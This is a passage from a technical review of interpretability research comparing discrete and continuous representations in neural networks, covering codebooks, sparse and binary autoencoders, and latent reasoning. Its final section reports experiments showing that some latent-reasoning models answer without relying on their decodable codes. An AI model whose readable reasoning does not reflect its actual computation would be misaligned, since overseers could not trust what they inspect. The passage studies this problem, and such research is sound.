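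The same problem affects the meanings the researchers found in strings describing photographs. They noticed that strings with the same first and last letters often described similar pictures, then counted how many pictures fit that pattern.

| First and last letters | Description | Photographs | Share that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R…I | person | 50 | 98% |
| T…F | indoor scene | 90 | 97% |
| B…M | sky | 46 | 93% |
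| G…M | landscape | 67 | 91% |
| N…C | black and white | 30 | 87% |
| T…G | food | 96 | 80% |
| Y…M | traffic | 209 | 78% |

These seven patterns cover 588 photographs, while the researchers built their test data from 40,000. An alphabet of 26 letters allows 676 pairs of first and last letters, so some patterns could be easy to name even if most have no clear meaning. The shares are also hard to interpret without a base rate. If half of all the photographs contained people, for example, "person" would fit about half of any random group.

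In the largest group, Y…M, many of the pictures that didn't show traffic showed refrigerators, cabinets or computers. The researchers suggest that the networks grouped these with cars and trains because of their square shapes. If so, "traffic" is the wrong name for the whole group, even though some of its pictures do show traffic.

In a stricter test, researchers would choose strings and edits at random and ask people who hadn't seen the results to predict the second network's answer. They could then make similar swaps between continuous vectors and see whether people's predictions were worse.

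### When a symbol's meaning depends on its neighbours

Kaiser and Bengio also edited discrete symbols themselves, without recruiting participants, and reported a success and a failure. The failure was their first text model, in which a symbol's meaning could depend on the symbols before it.

Their "EUR 50.00 per night" example suggests that later symbols matter too. They chose four symbols at random, and the model turned them into a sentence that began "All goods are subject to". When they replaced the third symbol with a copy of the second, the sentence began "All goods are charged EUR 50.00". The first two symbols hadn't changed, but the wording changed well within the first 32 characters, which is the length one symbol normally covers. The original sentence also contained no prices, although the second symbol was already in the sequence.

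This makes a dictionary of symbols much less useful. Each symbol has 16 bits, so there are 65,536 possible symbols. If the meaning of each depended on just one neighbour, a complete dictionary would need about 4.3 billion entries.

The problem arose partly because the encoder mixed information from neighbouring positions before each compression step, so a symbol could describe more than its own stretch of text. The second model, in which the same eight-character symbol produced "gallery" each time, left out this mixing.

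The context-free symbols each carried less useful information. In the first model, about 9.4 bits per symbol, or 59% of its capacity, helped a language model predict the text. In the second, the figure was 5.6 bits, or 35%. Kaiser and Bengio accepted the lower efficiency in the hope of getting symbols that didn't depend on context. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because each symbol in the second model also covered a quarter as much text.

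"Gallery" may also have been a lucky example. The word and the space after it are eight characters long, so they fit into one symbol. In ordinary text, the word can start anywhere in a block of eight characters. If it starts at the third character, the block ends after "galler" and the next one begins with "y". A reader who sees the symbol can expect the word "gallery", but can't be sure that the model will use that symbol whenever the word appears.

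Context affects CLVQ-VAE's codes differently, by changing which code a word gets. Garg and colleagues found that the word "entertainment" got code 137 in a negative review and code 73 in a positive one. For RoBERTa, about three quarters of the content words they examined in film reviews usually got different codes depending on the review's label. This is less of a problem for someone reading the codes, because code 137 can mean the same thing wherever it appears. Separating different uses of a word may even help. But predicting the code for a new occurrence of "entertainment" requires knowing whether the review is positive or negative.

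## Is it discreteness or sparsity that helps?

Most of the discrete representations that people have interpreted are also sparse. CLVQ-VAE, for example, gives each word one of 400 codes, so the other 399 are off. Such a representation might be interpretable because each code is either on or off, or because so few codes are on at once. To separate these explanations, researchers need representations that have one property without the other.

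### More features than neurons

Single neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts, and the usual explanation is superposition. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes superposition as a hypothesised mechanism that lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets a direction in the space of hidden vectors, and one neuron can contribute to many directions.

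Suppose a network must represent three features, A, B and C, in a hidden vector of only two numbers. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and add the directions of the active features. A later layer can detect a feature by taking the dot product of the hidden vector with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

| Active features | Hidden vector | Result for A | Result for B | Result for C |
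|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This works when one or two features are active but fails when all three are, so superposition depends on features being sparse. The features don't have to be discrete, because if A has strength 2, the hidden vector is (2, 0) and the result for A is 2. But the first number in the vector changes with all three features, so nobody could give it a simple name.

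### Codebook Features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, tried to undo superposition with codes that are both sparse and discrete. They inserted codebooks into trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and then fine-tuned the models. Each codebook compares a hidden vector a with its codes c_i and replaces a with the sum of the k most similar ones:

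$$a \;\to\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i, \qquad S = \text{the } k \text{ codes with the largest } \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors but not on their lengths. A code is either in the sum or not, so it has no strength of its own. With 10,000 codes to choose from, one choice carries at most 14 bits and a set of eight carries at most 91. A hidden vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each can carry 16,384 bits.

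To test the method on known features, they generated sequences from a machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state, the machine moves to one of ten others with equal probability. They wrote each path as a string of digits and trained a small transformer to predict the next digit.

In a model with k = 1, Tamkin and colleagues found codes that fire on one particular state and codes that fire on a particular digit after a particular state. The 100 possible features of the first type and 686 of the second far outnumber the 128 neurons in a layer. When a state code fired, the machine was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average. For the best single neuron for each state, the figure was 70.5%.

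They also replaced the code for one state with the code for another and checked the model's next prediction. When they did this in several layers at once, the prediction shifted almost entirely to what should follow the new state. Changing a single layer had much less effect.

The model paid for this with accuracy. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP part, which processes each position separately. The table shows what happened when they put codebooks in one or both parts. (The number of codes also varied between models.)

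| Codebooks | Correct next digits | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention only, k = 1 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 1 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 4 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 16 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 128 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

The precision and intervention results come from the model with k = 1 in both parts, which made the most mistakes. More than a third of the moves it generated were impossible for the machine. With k = 128, the model was nearly as accurate as the original, but a person would have to read 128 codes at each position instead of one.

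Even with k = 1, some codes stood for several states, especially in later layers. The second MLP layer used 1,027 codes and the last used only 247. States that shared a code tended to have similar next digits, so a good name for a code in a later layer might describe the next digits rather than the current state.

### Codebooks in language models

Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText dataset. Adding codebooks with k = 8 to the attention parts raised its loss from 2.41 to 2.74, about the same as the 2.72 of a 160-million-parameter model without codebooks. With k = 64, the loss was 2.55.

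To steer the topic of the model's text, the researchers looked for codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in a passage and kept those that seemed to track a topic. They then activated these codes at every token during generation. In the milder version, a topic code replaced the least similar of the eight active codes in a codebook, and in the stronger version it replaced all eight. The table shows the share of generated texts that mentioned the topic.

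| Topic | No steering | One code replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

Steering also worked in a much smaller model trained on children's stories. Mentions of dragons rose from 2.5% to 65%, and mentions of fire from 2.5% to 100%. The 2024 conference version of *Codebook Features* adds that codes could steer the gender of pronouns.

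These figures come from keyword searches, which measure topic only roughly. Any text containing "game" counted as being about video games, so a report on a football match could count too. But the increases are large, and in the examples the model introduces topics in mostly grammatical text.

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that codes are easier to steer with than continuous directions because the user doesn't have to try different strengths. But the table shows that the user still has to make a similar choice about how many codes to replace. Arad and colleagues steered models with the continuous units of sparse autoencoders, so successful steering isn't evidence for discreteness in particular.

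### Was discreteness responsible?

The state machine results suggest that codebooks can separate features that neurons mix together, but not that discreteness is the reason. To compare a neuron with a code, Tamkin and colleagues had to set a threshold above which the neuron counted as on. They chose the threshold at which the neuron detected the same share of cases as the code. Both were therefore on-or-off units in this comparison.

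The codes had other advantages. Each had its own learned direction, only one could be active at a time, and a codebook held up to 10,000 of them. Tamkin and colleagues also chose as state codes those that fire reliably on one state, so some of the precision comes from the selection. A sparse autoencoder with thresholds chosen the same way would be a better baseline, because it also has thousands of learned directions and few active units.

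The comparison for natural language has a stronger selection effect, because Tamkin and colleagues started with codes that seemed to have simple meanings, such as one that fires on years beginning with 2. They then wrote a search pattern for each meaning and looked for the neuron that best matched it. On average, the codes' precision was over 30% higher than the neurons'.

This procedure tests neurons on features that the researchers chose because codes already matched them. A neuron that fired only on years beginning with 19 would count as a failure. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias but expect it to be slight, partly because they searched every neuron in the network for the best match. (They put the number of neurons at 410 million, which is probably a mistake, since that is the number of parameters.) A fairer test would also start from neurons that look interpretable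 and search for the code that best matches each one.

In an appendix, Tamkin and colleagues compare codebooks with sparse autoencoders by argument. They describe a sparse autoencoder's features as directions and a codebook's features as points. A direction can have any strength, so it can hold more than one feature. For example, a network could take the strength x of a single direction and compute

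$$\text{softmax}(x,\; 2x - 1,\; 5x - 7)$$

The first entry is the largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2. Low, medium and high strengths could therefore stand for three unrelated things. A code with no strength can't do this, because it is either present or absent.

They concede that a network could use combinations of codes for one feature, or one code for several features, as the state machine's later layers did. They also concede that codes can't directly express graded features, such as how positive a review is, though a network could use different codes for different degrees.

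A codebook also changes the model people want to understand. When Tamkin and colleagues trained only the codebooks and froze the rest of the WikiText model, the model predicted 31% of tokens correctly, compared with 46% when they fine-tuned all of it. The readable codes therefore describe a model that has adapted to them, while a sparse autoencoder usually describes the original model.

### How sparse autoencoders work

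A sparse autoencoder's approximation of a hidden vector x, and the loss that it minimises during training, are:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

Here b is a constant vector, d_j is the learned direction of unit j and z_j is its strength. The first part of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest units for each token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the autoencoders had up to about 131,000 units, and fewer than 60 were active at once.

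Sparsity alone doesn't make a sparse autoencoder's units interpretable. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an extreme case with infinitely many units, only one active at a time. It could reconstruct every hidden vector perfectly by spreading its directions densely through the space, but the units would have no structure worth studying. Such a code would be little different from an enormous codebook, so making it discrete wouldn't make its units interpretable either.

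The data also limit what sparsity can separate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that learns only by reconstruction can reliably tell them apart without extra assumptions. For example, if every text that mentions thunder also mentions lightning in the same place, one unit for both reconstructs the data as well as two would, and does so more sparsely.

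### What a unit's strength means

The strength of a sparse autoencoder unit's activation can be ambiguous, a problem that codebooks avoid. If a unit for anger fires at 0.5 on one sentence and 3 on another, the second sentence might be angrier, or the model might just have higher confidence that it is angry. Tamkin and colleagues raise this problem in their appendix. The difference could also come from superposition, because interference between features can change a result. In the three-feature example, the result for A fell from 1 to 0.5 when B was also active, although A itself hadn't changed.

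When researchers name a unit, they often ignore how strongly it fires. *Position* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, which is an on-or-off definition for a continuous unit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) sets a higher standard, which requires showing that a unit fires exactly when a concept is present and also either explaining why it fires as strongly as it does or showing that the strength doesn't matter.

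A simple way to deal with weak activations is to ignore them. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only the contexts in which a unit's strength exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold improves the quality of the interpretations but leaves fewer units with enough contexts to interpret. This makes the catalogue of units more readable without changing the model, which may still use the activations below the threshold. (Elhage and colleagues had already raised a similar worry about Softmax Linear Units in 2022.)

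*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares two ways of matching units to concepts that people have labeled. One uses only whether a unit is on, while the other uses how strongly it is on. The paper favours the first method, partly because the labels are also yes or no. But such labels can't show whether a unit tracks how much of a concept is present. The paper also deliberately penalises units whose strengths encode several concepts, which makes sense if each unit should have one name but doesn't imply that all variation in strength is noise.

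### Removing the strengths

Researchers can remove the strengths to find out what they contribute, but the network may then need other units to carry the same information.

Suppose a direction can have eight strengths, from 0 to 7. Three on-or-off units that add 1, 2 and 4 can produce all of them, but the unit that adds 1 is on for strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 7, so it has no clear meaning. Seven units could instead each add 1 and switch on in turn as the strength rises. Each would have a clear meaning, such as "at least 3", but the code would need more units and more of them would be active. Replacing strengths with on-or-off units can therefore make a code less readable or less sparse.

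In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders in which each unit is either 0 or 1. They penalised the units' entropy and correlations over a batch of tokens instead of limiting the number of active units per token. A language model named each unit from the tokens that activated it most strongly, then judged whether new tokens fitted the name. The table compares the binary units with those of a TopK sparse autoencoder on two Llama models, scoring each unit by the share of new tokens that fitted its name.

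| Model and layer | Binary: units above zero | TopK: units above zero | Binary: average score | TopK: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 2,249 | 2,614 | 0.422 | 0.439 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 3,370 | 2,389 | 0.370 | 0.450 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 3,882 | 2,540 | 0.360 | 0.440 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 3,963 | 1,900 | 0.324 | 0.389 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 5,956 | 2,286 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

Cho and colleagues emphasise that their method found the largest number of interpretable units, which is true in four of the five settings when their other baselines are included. However, they count a unit as interpretable if its score is above zero, so a single matching token is enough. The binary units had a lower average score in every setting. Cho and colleagues think this is because the binary autoencoder also finds complex features that are hard to describe in words.

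The comparison doesn't isolate discreteness, because the two autoencoders also had different training objectives. The test also needed a strength for each activation, but binary units are only on or off. Cho and colleagues instead measured how far a unit's value was from its average, so a rarely active unit counted as stronger when it switched on than a frequently active one did.

Another of their experiments is more informative because it varies the number of strengths within the same method. They combined each group of one to four bits into one unit with 2 to 16 levels and kept the number of directions fixed.

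| Levels per unit | Reconstruction error | Units active often enough to score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 0.360 |
| 4 | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 0.371 |
| 8 | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 0.391 |
| 16 | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 0.376 |

Extra levels reduced the error by 40% and roughly halved the number of active units, while the average score rose slightly. Cho and colleagues suggest that binary units split continuous attributes into several pieces, which units with more levels can merge. In this test, making units closer to continuous didn't make them harder to name. However, the judge only checked whether tokens fitted a unit's name, so the test wouldn't have detected whether the levels carried unrelated information.

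Quirke and colleagues' results are more favourable to binary units. In their main experiments, on a model with 135 million parameters, binary units did better only without weighting by frequency. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, binary units did better with and without the weighting.

| Test on the larger model | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Is the highlighted token an activation? | 0.880 | 0.779 |
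| Same, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Does the passage contain an activation? | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Same, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

These numbers come from one training run of each kind, so they can't show whether the problem of very frequent units disappears in larger models. The two identical scores of 0.670 may be a copying error.

Quirke and colleagues also tested how well simple classifiers could detect concepts from a few units. On the smaller model, the binary version did 1.7 to 6.6 points better in three of the four layers they tested and 4.9 points worse in the first layer. (They write that the binary version did worse overall before extra fine-tuning, which doesn't match their table.) The results suggest that many of the concepts in the test depend little on a unit's exact strength.

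High scores can hide mistakes in binary units too. Quirke and colleagues examined a unit with perfect scores and a description about searching, and found that it failed to fire on several uses of "search" and related words. The scoring missed these cases because its negative examples were random passages, the same weakness that Huang and colleagues found in GPT-4's scoring of neurons.

They conclude that they can't recommend binary units for most purposes, and suggest mixing them with continuous units because some concepts vary by degree. The right mixture could depend on the data, so a method might have to learn which units need continuous values.

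*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* provides evidence that sparsity and discreteness can conflict. In its models, most of the connections between units are zero, so each unit receives input from only a few others. The researchers could explain a task with a smaller circuit, meaning a smaller set of connected units, when the model had fewer connections. But when they forced every unit to take one of two values, models with more connections generally coped better, for the same total number of parameters. One possible reason is that a unit with few connections has to use its exact value to pass on information that other models spread over many units.

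### Problems that sparsity leaves unsolved

Recent work has found several problems with sparse autoencoders that have little to do with whether activation strengths are continuous. One is that the units depend on how many can be active at once. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) took TopK autoencoders trained with 128 active units per token and allowed them only 64 or 32. At these lower limits, more of their units fired less than once in 100,000 tokens. A version trained for all these limits at once kept many more of its units in use.

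The way researchers choose which units to study can also mislead them. Some models have a few very large values in their hidden vectors, known as massive activations, which make most of the variation lie along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder can look accurate by reconstructing this direction well while making substantial errors elsewhere. Researchers often judge a unit's importance by removing it and measuring the effect. In these models, this test tends to select units that reconstruct the dominant direction, and many of them don't reappear when training starts from a different random seed.

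The paper's remedy is to handle the dominant direction separately, which improved the reconstruction of everything else and made the top-ranked units more reproducible. Binary units wouldn't obviously avoid the problem, since they also have to reconstruct the dominant direction, and it might take many of them to do it because each has a fixed strength.

### The same codes in two formats

The clearest attempt to separate discreteness from other properties comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, White and Machado (2023) trained agents in small grid worlds with walls, doors and keys. They compared three kinds of latent: dense continuous ones from an ordinary autoencoder, sparse continuous ones from a method called fuzzy tiling,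 and one-hot codes from a VQ-VAE.

They first trained world models, which predict what the agent will see after each action. Small world models predicted much better with one-hot codes, particularly for rare events such as picking up the key, but large enough models did about equally well with all the latents. The one-hot format therefore made the environment easier to learn but wasn't necessary for learning it.

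Meyer and colleagues then gave the codes from one VQ-VAE to two world models in different formats. One model received each code as a one-hot vector with 64 positions, and the other received the codebook vector, which also had 64 numbers. With three codes instead of 64, code 2 would be (0, 1, 0) in the first format and something like (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) in the second. Both formats contain the same information, but the model given one-hot vectors predicted far more accurately.

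Meyer and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the sparse, binary format rather than from discreteness. Both versions are discrete, since each vector has only 64 possible values, but only the one-hot version is sparse and gives each code its own position. The experiment doesn't show which of these two properties matters, and they acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of one-hot codes from that of codes that are only binary or only sparse.

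Discreteness may still have helped by stopping small errors from building up over 30 prediction steps. Meyer's master's thesis on the same work, *Characterizing Discrete Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), explains that the world model turns each prediction back into exact one-hot vectors before predicting the next step, which removes these errors. A world model that predicts codebook vectors gets this protection only if it also replaces each prediction with the nearest code.

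The sparse continuous latents show how much sparsity can do by itself. In another experiment, the grid layout changed at regular intervals, and agents had to adapt. The table shows the average reward per layout, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Latents | Grid with walls | Grid with a key and door |
|---|---|---|
| Dense continuous | 382 ± 33 | 866 ± 94 |
| Sparse continuous | 574 ± 57 | 1,033 ± 130 |
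| One-hot codes | 674 ± 21 | 1,324 ± 64 |

The sparse continuous latents closed about two thirds of the gap between dense and one-hot latents in one environment and about a third in the other. But they did little to help the world models with rare events, so sparsity doesn't explain the whole advantage of one-hot latents.

None of this measures whether people can read the latents. The two formats of the VQ-VAE code are almost equivalent for a person with the codebook, who can look up which code a vector stands for. A world model has to learn that mapping, which takes capacity a small model may not have.

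### Codes that are discrete but not sparse

*Lngram v2* (Zheng, Wen et al., 2026) studies a code that is discrete but dense. The method adds a memory to a transformer and uses discrete codes as lookup addresses. It computes 512 numbers from each hidden vector, keeps only whether each is positive, and groups the resulting bits in fours. This gives 128 codes with 16 possible values each. All 128 codes have a value for every token, so a person reading them can't ignore most of them, as they could with a sparse code.

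Zheng and colleagues tested how much meaning survives in the codes, using a model that processes images and text. For each new image, they found the ten reference images with the most similar codes and used them to predict which concepts it contained, such as people or giraffes. They did the same with the original continuous vectors. The table shows how much of the continuous vectors' accuracy the codes kept, after subtracting what a baseline could predict from information such as an image's source.

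| Layer | Concepts in the caption | Concepts in part of the image | Concepts anywhere in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.2% | 84.1% | 84.3% |
| 13 | 71.5% | 65.8% | 73.8% |

The codes therefore retained most of the meaning that this method could extract from the continuous vectors, even though they store only signs. But this result applies to all 128 codes together, and an algorithm extracted the meaning by comparing whole sets of codes.

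Single codes were much less informative. Zheng and colleagues found thousands of links between individual codes and concepts in the reference images, and about 66% of those they could check also held in new images. One code was strongly associated with giraffes, raising the chance that an image contained one from 2.4% to 21.7%, but nearly four out of five images with that code still had no giraffe. Another raised the chance of a person from 53.6% to 63.3%.

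Adding up the separate effects of all the codes kept only 32% to 55% of the continuous vectors' accuracy. The rest of what the codes conveyed depended on how they combined. Lngram v2 is thus a large-scale version of a code in which each digit has an arbitrary pattern of signs. Its units are fully discrete, but few have a meaning of their own. The codes were trained to be useful addresses, not to be readable, so a different objective might produce more readable codes in the same format.

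### Units with names from the start

Another way to get readable units is to train them on labeled concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The researchers built a list of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a separate model to label over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. Steerling-8B then learned to predict both the text and its concepts.

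The concepts are in a module just before the output, where their contributions add up to the score for each possible token. Each concept is a direction that a user can amplify or suppress, so people can name the concepts without reducing them to on-or-off codes. The names come from the labeled data. Like a concept bottleneck model with a side channel, the module also has a part for information the named concepts don't cover.

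Madsen and colleagues trained models of different sizes with and without the concept module. The module made the models slightly worse at predicting text, but this effect didn't grow with model size. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately, relied on them for more of their output, and kept named and unnamed information further apart. Some of these measures overlap with the training objective, so improvement with scale is less surprising than it would be for units that nobody had labeled.

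Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Most of the extra work is labeling, which codebooks and sparse autoencoders don't need. Researchers also can't use a labeled list to discover a concept its designers left out, but Tamkin and colleagues' codes matched features of the state machine that nobody had labeled for the model.

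## Does the model use the codes that people can read?

Suppose a shop has three boxes of four pens and sells two pens, and a language model has to work out how many are left. Before answering 10, the model produces a short sequence of codes, which a separate network translates as "3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 10". The translation shows that the codes contain the reasoning, but the model may have worked out the answer from the question without using them. An interpretation is faithful only if it describes what the model uses, not just what someone can decode from it.

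Researchers can tell these cases apart by changing the codes. If the model still outputs 10 after they swap in codes from a different problem, its answer didn't depend on the original codes. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), researchers already test written reasoning this way, by deleting, shuffling or editing the steps and measuring how the answer changes.

The most direct tests of readable codes come from research on latent reasoning. Language models usually solve hard problems by writing out their steps, called a chain of thought. This is slow, so some models instead pass through a series of latent states and write only the answer. In a common continuous version, the model feeds its last hidden vector back in as its next input. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen et al., 2026), a survey of such methods, points out that people can read written steps directly but not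 these vectors. A discrete version uses codes from a codebook instead.

### Discrete Latent Reasoning

The network that turned "Eliza" into "Ethan" and "meters" into "miles" is part of Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), the method that *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* proposes. DLR builds its codes from pictures of written solutions:

1. A program renders a written solution as an image. The encoder of DeepSeek-OCR2, a model that reads text from images, turns the image into a short sequence of vectors.
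2. DLR adds some random noise to each vector and replaces the vector with the nearest of 10,000 codebook vectors. The noise helps spread the choices over more of the codebook.
3. A decoder learns to reconstruct the written solution from the codes. The encoder, codebook and decoder train together on about a million solutions.
4. The language model gets the 10,000 codes as new tokens. It learns to read a question, produce the codes for a solution, and then write the answer.

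On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, DLR replaces roughly 127 tokens of written reasoning with about six codes. A four-billion-parameter model solved 26.2% of the problems when it answered directly, 48.0% with DLR and 81.2% with written steps. Reinforcement learning raised the DLR score to 63.3%.

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* argues that continuous states are hard to inspect or correct because they have no fixed anchors to align with the steps of a solution. The examples of decoded text from its discrete framework, DLR, don't assign meanings to individual codes, so people have to rely on the decoder to interpret them. The paper calls DLR the first discrete latent reasoning framework, but *Token Assorted* (2025) had already trained a VQ-VAE to turn written steps into discrete latent tokens and back, and *ImgCoT* (2026) had used a codebook of visual tokens.

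Six choices from 10,000 codes carry at most about 80 bits, which is very little for a whole paragraph, so the decoder has to fill in a lot. It also isn't given the question, so if the codes leave out a person's name, it can only guess. This could explain the wrong names and units. It also means that when the decoder gets specific numbers right, they probably came from the codes.

The decoded numbers are sometimes wrong too. In one problem, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The task is to find how many years it will take to earn money from the tree. The decoded reasoning multiplies 90 by $1.50 to get $135, treats this as the total earnings, and multiplies it by 12, but the model still gives the correct answer, one year. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* attributes the mismatch to noise in the reconstruction and still describes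 the codes as a reliable causal carrier of the computation. But the decoded steps don't lead to the answer, so either the decoder misread the codes or the model got the answer some other way.

DLR's training doesn't rule out the second explanation. During supervised training, a stop-gradient keeps the decoder's errors from affecting the language model. During reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward when a second language model, given the question and the decoded text, reaches the right answer. This rewards codes that decode into helpful text, whether or not DLR's own answer depends on them.

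### Replacing the codes

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, tested this on 300 GSM8K problems with their own reproduction of DLR, which had supervised training but no reinforcement learning. For comparison, they tested Render-of-Thought (RoT), a continuous method that also learns from images of written solutions and produces 32 vectors per problem. In one test, they kept the question fixed and changed the latents that the model used to write its answer. In another, they kept the latents and removed the question.

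| What the model received | DLR accuracy | RoT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and its own latents | 53% | 43% |
| Question and another problem's latents | 53% | 42% |
| Question and the same latents for every problem | 53% | 43% |
| Question and random latents | 52% | 1% |
| Question and no latents | 51% | 1% |
| Its own latents and no question | 1% | 2% |

DLR's accuracy barely depended on its codes. Without them, it gave six fewer correct answers out of 300, a difference small enough to be chance. The codes did have some effect on its answers, since 7% changed when Wei and colleagues swapped codes between problems, but accuracy didn't fall.

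RoT failed without its latents but worked equally well with latents from another problem, so the latents can't have given the model any information about the particular problem. Wei and colleagues interpret them as interchangeable control signals. RoT seems to need vectors of a familiar kind in those positions before it can answer. Someone who only deleted the latents would have wrongly concluded that RoT reasons with them.

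Wei and colleagues also gave each model's latents to the DeepSeek-OCR2 decoder and counted how many arithmetic steps of the correct solution appeared in the decoded text. DLR's text contained 53% of the steps for the same problem and 13% of those for a different problem. For RoT, both figures were 1%. DLR's codes therefore held information about the problem, although the model hardly used them to answer.

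The decoder may have been a poor match for RoT, which learned to imitate vectors from a different encoder. RoT's vectors could contain some reasoning that DeepSeek-OCR2 can't decode. But the swap test doesn't depend on a decoder, and it shows that RoT's answers didn't need any such reasoning.

Attention, which measures how much a model draws on each part of its input, would have been misleading about RoT. While writing answers, RoT directed 33% of its attention to the latents, compared with 5% for DLR, even though the content of RoT's latents made no difference.

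### Was this a fair test of DLR?

Wei and colleagues propose a continuous method that competes with DLR, so they have an interest in finding fault with it. They also tested only one system of each kind, so their results can't show that models in general ignore readable discrete latents or use continuous ones that have no content. There seems to be no independent replication.

The reproduced DLR model may differ from the original. It scored 44% on the full test set, while the original scored 48.0%. It scored higher on the 300 problems, at 53%, but these may have been easier than average, as RoT also did better on them. More importantly, the intervention tests gave DLR six "pooled" codes per problem, whereas the original model determines how many codes to produce. If pooling made the codes harder for the model to use, the tests would understate how much DLR normally relies on them.

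It is also surprising that DLR got 51% of the 300 problems right after losing its codes, since a model trained to answer directly got 26.2% of the full test set right. The difference in test problems could explain the whole gap only if the 300 were extremely easy. Perhaps learning to predict the codes taught DLR to do more of the calculation internally. In that case, the codes were useful during training even if the finished model could answer without them.

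The version with reinforcement learning may rely on its codes more. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* reports no swap or deletion test, but it does report the effect of forcing this version to stop after a fixed number of codes. Stopping after four lowered its average accuracy on four sets of problems from 63.2% to 50.8%. A limit of ten lowered it by 2.7 points, even though it shortened the average sequence only slightly.

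These losses don't show that the content of the codes matters. RoT's accuracy also collapsed when researchers interfered with its latents, even though latents from any other problem worked as well as its own. Forcing DLR to stop makes it answer when it would normally have continued, which alone could cause mistakes. Swapping complete code sequences between problems would be a better test.

### Why would a model ignore its own codes?

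Wei and colleagues blame the training objective that they say both methods share. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(y \mid x, z) + \lambda\, L_{\text{repr}}(z, c)$$

where x is the question, z is the sequence of latents, y is the correct answer and c is a written solution. The first term rewards correct answers. The second makes the latents resemble or encode the written solution, and λ sets its weight.

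This objective doesn't require the model to use the codes to reach its answer. The model can satisfy the first term by computing the answer from the question, and the second by producing codes that a decoder can translate. In the pen problem, the question already contains every number the model needs. A model whose answer doesn't depend on z can still have a low loss if it can do the arithmetic internally.

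This explains how the model could bypass the codes, but not why it did. During DLR's supervised training, the codes before each answer come from a correct solution, which often includes the answer itself, so the model could have lowered its loss by learning to read them. Perhaps the codes, which were new tokens, were too hard to read compared with the familiar words of the question, but the experiments don't test this.

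The objective isn't specific to discrete codes either. RoT's latents are continuous, and the model didn't use their content either. If the diagnosis is right, changing the latents' format won't make a model use them, but changing the training might.

### Training the model to need its latents

Wei and colleagues built their own method, Continuous Anchored Latent Reasoning (CALR), to remove this shortcut. They first compress images of written solutions into 32 continuous vectors. Then they train a second network, the reader, to recover both the answer and the written solution from the vectors without seeing the question. They freeze the reader and train the main model to produce vectors that work with it. The loss is

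$$-\log p_r(y \mid z) - \eta \log p_r(c \mid z) - \lambda \log p_d(c \mid z)$$

where p_r is the reader's distribution, p_d is that of the DeepSeek-OCR2 decoder, and η and λ are weights. The question x appears nowhere to the right of a bar. The reader can therefore learn about the problem only through z, so vectors that leave out essential information lead to wrong answers.

In the main version, the model generates the answer itself and has access to both the question and the vectors. Training still includes the frozen reader and sometimes hides the question from the part of the model that answers.

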